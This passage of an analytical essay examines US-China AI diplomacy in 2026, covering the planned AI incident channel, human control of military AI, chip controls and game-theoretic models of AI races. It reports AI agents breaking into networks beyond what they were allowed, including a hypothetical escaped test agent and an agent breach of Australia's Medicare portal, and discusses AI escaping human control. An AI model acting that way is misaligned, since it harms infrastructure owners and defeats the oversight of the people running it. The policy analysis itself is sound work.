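| Safety makes governments bolder | Risky behaviour increases after a safety measure begins | Risky behaviour falls, or rises just as much where no such measure exists |
| Managing a rivalry breeds complacency | A government prepares less for war after signing an agreement | Both governments keep arming while they use their channels |
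| Safety measures favour the stronger side | The weaker country becomes more willing to join as its forces catch up | It still refuses when the two sides are roughly equal |
| Contact leads to reconciliation | Contact continues under new leaders, and concessions on the main disputes follow | Contact continues for many years and the disputes remain |

The Cold War offers some support for the first view and counts against the claims about complacency and reconciliation. It provides less evidence about boldness, because the superpowers backed opposing sides in local wars both before and after they secured their nuclear forces.

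To tell whether a risk-reduction measure made crews bolder at sea, researchers would need the number of dangerous encounters per patrol before and after it began. A count of incidents is not enough, because if encounters and patrols both double, crews have not become more reckless. Researchers could also compare the American and Chinese navies, which have agreed rules, with China's coast guard, which has resisted them. But the rules might not explain any difference, since Beijing may have excluded the coast guard because it already planned to use it aggressively.

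Recent agreements between Washington and Beijing are weak evidence of either government's longer-term aims. As The American Conservative points out, they could be part of a lasting reset or a temporary lull, and each government could easily reverse them. A concession that requires sacrifice, of the kind Kupchan describes, would be better evidence that the two are moving towards a settlement.

An early test may come in January 2027, when the Busan truce expires. If it isn't renewed, or if the United States approves a large arms sale to Taiwan, Beijing will have to decide whether to keep its military channels open. It cut several of them after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Keeping them open through a comparable quarrel would be the best evidence so far that China will keep talking about safety while relations worsen.

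## What the United States and China have agreed on AI while competing

Washington and Beijing began discussing a line for AI emergencies in 2023, and in September 2026 they agreed to set one up. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the line is working. Meanwhile, the United States kept tightening its controls on the chips that Chinese AI companies need.

### From Geneva to Mythos

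President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the subject at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel. The two leaders authorised talks, which opened in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly, according to four people who attended. The Americans wanted to discuss AI that escapes human control. The Chinese officials treated this as an academic worry and quickly turned to export controls.

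Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. They had some reason to, since the United States had been restricting chip sales to China since 2022 and a limit on new capabilities might have preserved the American lead in AI.

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers only the final decision, which is less than the agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control that the Los Angeles Times describes. A government could still let AI sort radar signals and estimate the chance of an attack, and a person would then decide whether to launch based on that estimate.

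Sullivan urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but the team showed little interest. That changed in spring 2026, when the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that Anthropic withheld it from the public. Both governments were alarmed. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior American official said the White House wanted a channel for communicating about AI, like those the two countries already had in other fields.

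Mythos also showed Chinese companies how far behind they were. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". Leaders of China's top laboratories had been complaining that they lacked computing power, so Mythos gave Beijing another reason to want American chips, as well as a reason to talk about safety.

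After the May summit, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* mentions that both worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. This was easier to start with than runaway AI, because criminals threaten both countries and neither government has to admit a fault of its own.

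### What the governments agreed in September

On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment used to make them. Those controls were the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, said only that the talks had been "not bad".

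Trump seemed to be heading in the opposite direction. On 24 September, hours before he appeared with Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Two days earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) sees a gap between Trump's public posture and his administration's private diplomacy.

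The United States and China can agree on an incident channel while competing because it does not restrict what any company may build. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead also gave him more room to approve the talks. If he is right, China catching up could weaken American support for the channel. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

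Both governments published the results of the summit on 26 September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives nearly the same account, but uses the term AI instead of SI. Neither government described how the channel would work.

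The two governments use different terms for AI, which could cause trouble. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use his term, yet Chinese officials kept using "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a strict reader could take the term to exclude the agents that have caused incidents so far. Trump applies it to all AI, and Chinese officials probably understand this, but the negotiators will have to write down which systems they mean.

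The Chinese list also included a plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw such working-level arrangements as an effort to make the calm last longer than the two leaders' friendship. Trump had also pressed for nuclear arms talks among the United States, Russia and China, which the White House mentioned but China's list of eight outcomes did not.

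### Shenzhen and the chip rule

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese access to advanced AI chips in overseas data centres. It took effect three days later, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Chinese companies that could not import these chips had been able to rent time on them abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, explains that chips now need a licence if they go to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

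Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such chips, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times (November 2026), *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But Xi broke with nearly five decades of precedent to greet Trump at the airport. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. Later that day the two presidents joined Vladimir Putin for talks that, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026), might prove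 "a quickly forgotten photo op", and issued their declaration on nuclear war.

In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent described the best-known result for AI, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that a rule against launching a major military operation without a human involved had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that the H200, the second-best AI chip from the American company Nvidia, remained the most advanced one China could buy under licence.

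Bessent described the military understanding in two ways. He said at one point that humans should take part in any military decision an AI makes, and at another that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks, so the two versions can't be checked against a text.

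His remark about competition is only partly right. Both countries can require a person's approval for a major attack without giving up any research, and the rule does not depend on who has better chips. But approval takes time, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to decide faster than their adversaries. Liao also warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if nobody has defined which decisions people must make.

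An army that fears losing a battle while an officer thinks has a reason to give that officer ten seconds to decide and call it human control. Inspectors could not distinguish this from real human control, a problem Schelling noted with early warning systems. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding may still help officers in either country who want to resist handing such decisions to machines.

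The events of November are some evidence that safety talks can be kept separate from the chip dispute. In 2024 Chinese officials had turned a meeting about safety into one about export controls. In 2026 they accepted a channel even though the Americans had refused to negotiate over those controls, and they kept talking after a new restriction. Officers from both countries also met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). China had cancelled similar talks in 2022 because of the dispute over Taiwan.

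But Beijing may be keeping the talks going because of the chip dispute. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China badly needs to stop chip controls from escalating, and that Trump is Xi's best hope for that. Looser controls were also among Xi's main requests in September. If she is right, Beijing has accepted a separate agenda for AI safety but still hopes that cooperating on safety will win it concessions on chips. It could lose patience if the controls keep tightening.

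### What Beijing means by strategic stability

In Shenzhen the two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi applies "strategic stability" to the whole relationship, while American specialists mostly use it for measures that make war between nuclear rivals less likely. At the White House in September he described a relationship in which cooperation is the mainstay, competition stays within proper limits, differences are kept under control and both countries can expect peace. In the same talks he asked the United States to oppose independence for Taiwan, to lay a foundation for strategic cooperation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026)).

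The two governments had already explained the phrase differently in May, as Liu's comparison of their statements shows in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, linked stability to respect for China's "core interests", acceptance of each country's path of development, and the three joint communiqués on which US-China relations rest. Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries. The White House fact sheet omitted Taiwan and dealt mostly with trade. Liu calls the result managed rivalry, with its sources untouched. The Heritage Foundation, writing from a more hawkish position in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), also expects future meetings to limit risks rather than resolve the main conflicts.

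The American wording has changed slightly since then. In May the White House described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity", and in September both governments added "respect" before those words. The addition commits Washington to nothing specific, but Chinese officials often use "respect" to mean respect for their position on Taiwan, and they may later quote the word back to Washington. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar trouble with the Basic Principles of 1972, which each interpreted in its own favor.

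For Washington, the phrase describes a rivalry that both sides manage. Beijing wants that too, but on terms that would include something close to a partial settlement over Taiwan. Trump has not clearly accepted those terms. In Shenzhen he said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, which is the older American wording, but he did not say that it opposes independence. Neither president has made the kind of concession that began the reconciliations Kupchan describes, one that gives up something important and is hard to reverse.

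Xi's view of AI follows the same pattern. In September he said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and "not guard against each other". A government that believes this will see export controls as a failure of the relationship, whereas Bessent can treat them as a separate subject.

### An agent in the wrong network

The channel's supporters have in mind accidents that could be mistaken for attacks. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents gaining access to sensitive infrastructure in the United States or China. He thought it was unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

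Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can find security flaws. Someone misconfigures the test and leaves the agent connected to the internet. The agent breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity company, copies passwords, and reaches a computer that can switch off power to a city. Nobody in the US government ordered this or knows about it.

#### Detection

Either company might notice first, and both might take weeks. The American company would have records of everything the agent did, but someone would have to read them. Governments can be slow to learn of such incidents even when the two countries are on friendly terms. In June 2026, an agent built by OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age (November 2026), *Australia plots AI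 crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

Governments cannot warn each other about such intrusions if companies keep them secret, so the channel would work much better if each country required its AI companies to report them within hours. Stanciuc mentions an American plan to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, which would help if the laboratories agreed.

#### Attribution

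Chinese investigators might trace the commands to rented servers in a third country. They might even identify the model that wrote them, but that would not tell them who was running it. Criminals and intelligence agencies can both rent a commercial model, and anyone can download an open-weight one, whose developer has published its trained parameters. Both governments also deliberately break into foreign networks, so an accident caused by an agent could look exactly like ordinary espionage or preparation for a wartime attack.

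#### The message

Suppose the American company notices after a day and tells its government, which contacts Beijing. The engineers at the electricity company would need to know when the agent got in, which machines it reached, which passwords it copied, whether it left any software behind, and whether the American company has shut it down. A general expression of regret would be of little use to them. Much of this information is technical data that software could read directly. The 1963 hotline printed sentences for a head of government, but most of a useful AI warning would go to people several ranks below.

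#### Reasons to believe it

Washington would call the intrusion an accident even if it were espionage, so the claim alone does not prove that it was one. Suppose 100 such intrusions happen over the years, half of them accidents and half espionage.

A warning that arrives before Beijing has noticed anything is much better evidence of an accident, because a spy agency rarely reveals an operation that is going well. If such a warning comes in 20 of the 50 accidents but only one of the 50 spying operations, it lowers the chance of espionage to 1 in 21, or about 5%.

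Once a channel exists, silence looks more suspicious than before, even if the only reason for it is that an engineer in California has not checked the records. By the same numbers, when no early warning comes, 30 accidents and 49 spying operations remain, so the chance of espionage rises to about 62%.

The American company could also hand over the agent's instructions and a log of its commands. Chinese investigators could compare the log with traces on their own machines, much as the Soviet navy could check Johnson's denial in 1967 by looking at the American carriers. The log would be hard to fake because it would have to match evidence that only the Chinese side has. But a full log would also reveal how the American model works, and any Chinese question about the log would reveal what Chinese defenders can detect, so each government would be tempted to withhold something.

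Plain assurances are sometimes useful. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) recalls that in 2020 American officials learned that China's armed forces feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly promised his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack. An attacker could have made the same promise, yet Ruhl counts the call among the cases where a hotline appears to have reduced tensions. Perhaps it mattered that the promise came from Milley, and the AI channel does not yet have a comparable figure.

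#### The response

If Beijing believes the warning, the electricity company can disconnect the affected machines and change its passwords, while the American company shuts the agent down and deletes what it copied. The two governments would also need to agree not to retaliate while investigators compare evidence. All this has to happen quickly because an agent runs continuously and can try many routes at once.

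Defenders may also need help from AI. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his company tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. Roytburg reports that the company used an open Chinese model instead. A well-designed channel might therefore include a way for defenders to get emergency permission from a model's developer.

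In the reverse case, a Chinese agent is in an American water system and an official in Washington calls Beijing on the hotline. The outcome then depends on whether someone in Beijing may answer without first getting approval. Many of China's existing hotlines allow up to 48 hours for a reply, during which an agent can do a great deal.

### What the two governments have left undefined

Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in written comments to AFP whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash. Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This would cover the runaway agent in the Chinese network. It is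 less clear who should send the warning if criminals in a third country use a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital.

Model theft would be a poor subject for the channel. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. It did not accuse the Chinese government of approving this. If each side could use the channel for such complaints, officials would soon be using it to argue about who is ahead in AI. Most of the Cold War measures that lasted were narrow, which is a reason to begin with AI agents that have escaped control or entered a network by mistake.

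The threshold for sending a warning also matters. If the two governments warn each other only about events that plainly affect national security, they may wait until they are sure, and by then the agent may have moved on. If they report every suspicious login, the recipients will stop reading. They could partly avoid these problems by sending an early notice without committing to an explanation, then a fuller report a day or two later.

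It is also unclear who will answer. Bessent and He led the first dialogue, and Taiwan's United Daily News reports that officials are preparing the next one within the trade talks. China has usually broken off military contacts over Taiwan, so a line run by economic officials might survive such a quarrel. But it would be more exposed to a fight over tariffs, and the trade truce expires in January. Finance officials also do not investigate intrusions, so while the agent was still at work, they would have to find someone who does.

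According to EconoTimes, no public statement explains what happens after an alert. The receiving government might have to reply within a set time or hand over evidence, or it might have no obligation. Without a rule, officials may hesitate to send a warning because the other side could treat it as a confession and demand compensation. Private reviews between professionals made such admissions easier for the American and Soviet navies. A similar yearly meeting of AI security specialists might do the same, but private companies would have to take part, and they would also have to consider their shareholders and lawyers.

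Ruhl proposed several of these elements two years before the September agreement. He suggested either a dedicated line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI on the existing ones, with a list of reportable accidents modelled on the nuclear accidents agreement of 1971. He also thought the two countries might notify each other of large training runs and new AI-enabled weapons. These notifications would be much harder to keep separate from the competition, because a rival would learn more about a company's progress from notice of a training run than from an accident report.

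In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wider version to the UN Security Council. He wanted to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways for governments to check each other's promises, and then build a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. A direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia about the intrusion in June. But two governments can agree on wording more easily than 190 can, and the United States and China produce most of the strongest models.

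### Where the Cold War models fit badly

Specialists in both countries like the 1972 naval agreement as a model. The US National Security Commission on AI proposed an agreement based on it for incidents between autonomous systems, and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's army, has praised it as a way to manage the rivalry, according to Ruhl. This model suits robot ships and drones that meet in the open, where each side can see what the other's machine is doing, but it is much less suited to software agents.

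| | Hotline, 1963 | Naval agreement, 1972 | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls what might cause the incident | Governments and their armed forces | Naval officers | Often private companies or their customers |
| How the other side notices | Radar, ships and diplomats | Crews see it happen | Computer records, perhaps weeks later |
| How it can check an explanation | With its own forces, in some cases | Both crews were there | By comparing records, if the other side shares them |
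| Who answers | The other leader | Naval officers who meet every year | Not announced |

The biggest difference is who controls the danger. Kosygin could send orders to the Soviet fleet and Johnson to the American one, though an individual officer might disobey. Bessent cannot switch off an AI agent that belongs to a company, and may not know it exists. He would have to ask the company, which might be a small start-up using a model that somebody else built.

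The naval rules also rested on both fleets' right to be on the high seas, and governed how captains behaved once they were close. No foreign agent has a right to be inside a power company's network. There is no safe distance to agree on, and a government that discussed proper conduct inside such networks might seem to be accepting intrusions. The two governments could more easily agree on withdrawal, for instance that either one, on finding its agent in the other's infrastructure, must remove it at once and disclose what it touched.

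Espionage raises another difficulty, because an intelligence agency could steal what it wants and then blame a runaway AI agent. Navies have less reason to stage a collision and call it an accident, since collisions usually harm both crews. If Washington used the excuse of a runaway agent too often, Beijing would stop believing it, even when it was true. That might discourage abuse somewhat, but agencies that work in secret do not always consider how their operations will affect diplomats' credibility.

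The nuclear risk reduction centres may be a better template than the leaders' hotline, because their staff learn each other's procedures by exchanging routine notices. An AI version could also begin with routine messages, such as notice that an American model has a newly discovered flaw that criminals could exploit. Its staff would then have some practice before they had to handle an alarming message.

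### The dialogue planned for November

Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue in November. In a 10 November speech reported by *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected it to cover how each country tests advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command. United Daily News gave the date as 27 November.

It is unclear whether the session took place, because neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December. They may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. The Korea Times also wrote in September that the promised exchange might just be the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, where the two leaders did discuss AI.

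The chip dispute remains unresolved. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal could strain the two countries' improved relations. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could name the offices that will run the channel. Those offices could then begin by sending test messages, as the operators of the 1963 hotline did.

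## When the AI race is itself the source of danger

An incident channel helps with events that nobody ordered, such as an agent breaking into the wrong network. It helps much less with a danger that both governments have knowingly accepted. Suppose Washington and Beijing each believe the next generation of AI has a 5% chance of escaping human control, and each truthfully tells the other so. They have no misunderstanding to correct, yet both may still let their companies continue, because each expects the other to continue and would rather face the danger as the leader than as the follower.

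The hotline was of little use to Carter in December 1979 because Brezhnev had invaded Afghanistan deliberately. But Brezhnev wanted what he was fighting for, whereas neither government in the AI race wants AI to escape control.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race between the United States and China to build AI far more capable than people. The first is that a country's rival might win. The second is that the race might cause a war, either by leaving less time for decisions in a crisis or by making one government fear that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. The third is that both countries might lose control of the systems they build.

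Loss of control could result from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers reward a system for behaving well in training, but many goals can produce the same behaviour, so they cannot be sure which goal it has learned. A direct line between governments might help them avoid a war in a crisis, but they could lose control of AI even without a crisis between them.

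### Two teams that cut safety on purpose

Much of the formal work on this problem builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

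A disaster is worth 0 to every team. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams, suppose μ and enmity are both 1 and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60% and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety until a further cut would no longer raise their expected payoff. For n teams this happens at s = μ/(en), which is 0.5 here. Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is now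 50% and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25. Both teams can work this out beforehand, but neither can raise its expected payoff by being more careful alone.

Lower enmity removes the temptation to cut safety. If e is 0.5 and both teams choose complete safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.75, because losing to a careful rival is still worth something. A team that cut its safety level to 0.9 would get about 0.74, so both teams stay at complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

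The result also depends on what the teams know about each other. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams, with μ still at 1.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% |

Teams are safest in every case when they know nothing about either side's capability. When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The weaker team could win by choosing a safety level low enough to make up the difference, so the stronger team cuts its own precautions until overtaking it is no longer worthwhile for the weaker team. The stronger team's safety level ends up equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, that safety level is 0.2, and the winner's AI has an 80% chance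 of causing a disaster.

This seems to contradict Schelling, who thought rivals could stop building missiles sooner if they knew each other's true numbers. But his rivals only wanted enough missiles to feel safe, whereas these teams want to finish first, and a team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. At an enmity of 0.5, sharing information is safer than each team knowing only its own capability. The reverse is true if capability matters more relative to skimping on safety. With μ at 2, the risk is about 19% when each team knows only its own capability and 23% when both teams' capabilities are public. The model therefore gives clearer support for reducing hostility than for increasing openness.

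Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Political reconciliation would probably help with all of these. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that rivals could get a similar effect by agreeing to share the prize. If both teams promise to give half of any winnings to causes they value as highly as their own success, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5, and when capabilities are public the risk falls from 67% to 42%. Between governments, this would be a partial settlement, dividing the gains from AI while the rivalry continued. But a country with the world's most powerful AI might be strong enough to break its promise.

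Reconciliation between Washington and Beijing would still leave companies racing each other. Two American companies have no geopolitical dispute to settle, but each may lose most of the market if the other develops advanced AI first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies in one country during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power they devote to making AI more capable would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 6%.

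Gan takes the assumptions of 18 months and 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule cuts it to about 4%. How much the rule helps therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is. In both cases, the companies race even without hostility between their governments.

*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) finds that rivals may build a technology that could destroy them, even if they all value survival much more than winning. In its model, rivals end up with the same safety restrictions even if some fear a catastrophe more than others.

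### When rivals would pause

The teams in the Oxford model choose once and cannot react to each other. In reality, a laboratory or government can watch its rival and change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. The firms care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

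A safety threshold marks how capable AI can become before safety research and institutions fall behind. It rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance at full speed. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. This rate can grow as the more advanced firm moves further above the threshold.

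A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. In one of the examples, a firm's own progress affects its profits twice as strongly as its rival's, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, there are three possible outcomes:

- If the hazard is below 0.5, both firms race, because faster growth is worth more to them than the risk it brings.
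- If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or keep pace with the threshold. Both would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.
- If the hazard is above 1, pacing can last but permanent racing cannot, because even a firm whose rival never slows would gain by slowing for a while.

A hazard of 0.5 gives about a 39% chance of disaster in each unit of time, though the unit is arbitrary. Self-interested firms may therefore accept a lot of danger before they prefer to pause. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its own future profits in a disaster. A firm that also cared about harm to others would pause at a lower hazard.

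Between the two cutoffs, the firms are in much the same position as the hunters in Rousseau's stag hunt. In one such case, a firm that is slightly ahead and slows down alone earns about 1.5% less than if it keeps racing. A small change in what it expects its rival to do could therefore change its decision. Talks between governments might help, but a promise to slow down would not be enough, because a government that planned to race would also want its rival to slow down and so would make the same promise.

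A pause requires more of the leader than of its rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader waits for it or keeps pace with the threshold. The United States would have to let Chinese laboratories catch up, which its chip controls are meant to prevent.

A pause can also come too late. The hazard depends on how far the best AI is above the threshold, so existing AI stays dangerous after development stops. If safety research is far behind, pausing would mean giving up growth for a long time while still facing a high risk, so the firms prefer to race.

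Hidden progress makes cooperation even harder. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how advanced they are. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed and a firm can race for six months before its rival notices. The firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work and keeps it even if the rival then starts racing. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing therefore lasts only if rivals can discover cheating soon enough. Below the lower cutoff, faster discovery does not help, and above the upper one, the firms can pace however long discovery takes.

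Secret preparation can end restraint. In September 1961, the Soviet Union ended the informal pause in nuclear testing with a series of tests it had prepared in secret.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators work inside them and track unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues, however, found that knowing about rivals' progress could make a race more dangerous. These conclusions differ mostly because of whether rivals still have time to respond to each other. If they don't, knowing that the race is close only tempts them to cut safety, but if they do, knowing about each other's progress lets them punish cheating, so each has less reason to cheat.

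### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives a much gloomier account of the same problem. It considers two countries close to deploying an AI that would give decisive power to whichever deployed it first. Tan's central claim is that the prospect of a disaster, however large, would not deter either country if it would harm both equally.

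Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of working safely, the prize for deploying it first is worth 20, and deploying it costs 8. If there is a catastrophe, each country loses 100, whichever of them causes it. The country that deploys first expects 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8, or −12. The country that lets its rival go first expects −0.2 × 100, or −20. Going first is a bad choice, but it is 8 points better than coming second. If each country would lose 200 instead, the figures are −32 and −40, and going first is still 8 points better. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whichever country goes first, so it cancels out of the comparison.

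Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, a country prefers to go first if the prize is worth more than 10, but deploying the AI has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 35. If the loss from a catastrophe is 200, the second threshold rises to 60 while the first stays at 10. A more dangerous technology therefore makes the region larger.

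Restraint is safer under nuclear deterrence than in an AI race. A country that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive if its rival also refrains, and it can threaten to retaliate if the rival attacks. The more destructive a war would be, the more reason the country has to hold back. But declining to deploy a dangerous AI does not protect a country from an accident with its rival's AI.

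The argument is even stronger if each country thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a country gives its own AI an 80% chance of success and its rival's a 70% chance. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 points, going first is now 18 points better than coming second. If it counts as a loss of 200, the advantage grows to 28. The people most afraid of a disaster then have the strongest reason to hurry. Bessent's case for keeping the American lead over Chinese models rests on similar reasoning.

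Tan's conclusion depends on the rival deploying its AI if the first country waits. Like the British railway memorandum of 1903, Tan's comparison leaves out the case in which neither side acts, and including that case can change the answer. If no deployment is worth 0 to both countries, going first is better only if the rival is more than 60% likely to deploy when the first country waits. If the catastrophe is a loss of 200, the threshold rises to 80%, so a worse catastrophe does deter a country from going first.

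This is Ellsberg's critical risk again, with −12 as the value of striking first and −20 as the value of being struck. Critical risk also explains most of Tan's disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh. Tan considers the last stage of a race in which the other side's acceleration is the default, while the two firms that Fudenberg and Koh describe can still influence each other. Tan acknowledges a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that cooperation could be stable if the rivals chose before the race began.

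It is uncertain which description fits the United States and China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. But Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American decision to race to beat China could prompt China to start racing too, as the security dilemma would predict.

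Experts also disagree about whether the first country to build very advanced AI would gain lasting control. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against such AI, and other analysts expect espionage to eliminate any lead. If they are right, the argument for racing is weaker because going first brings less advantage.

Tan suggests guaranteeing the loser part of the prize, as Bova and colleagues do. With the original numbers, the loser would need about 42% of the prize for the countries to be as cautious as a planner who counted both countries' losses would want. Verification would help early on, because a country that can see its rival is years away from deployment can take its time. Near the end it could increase the danger, because a country that learned its rival was about to win might deploy an unsafe system first.

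### Whether pacing is a third aim

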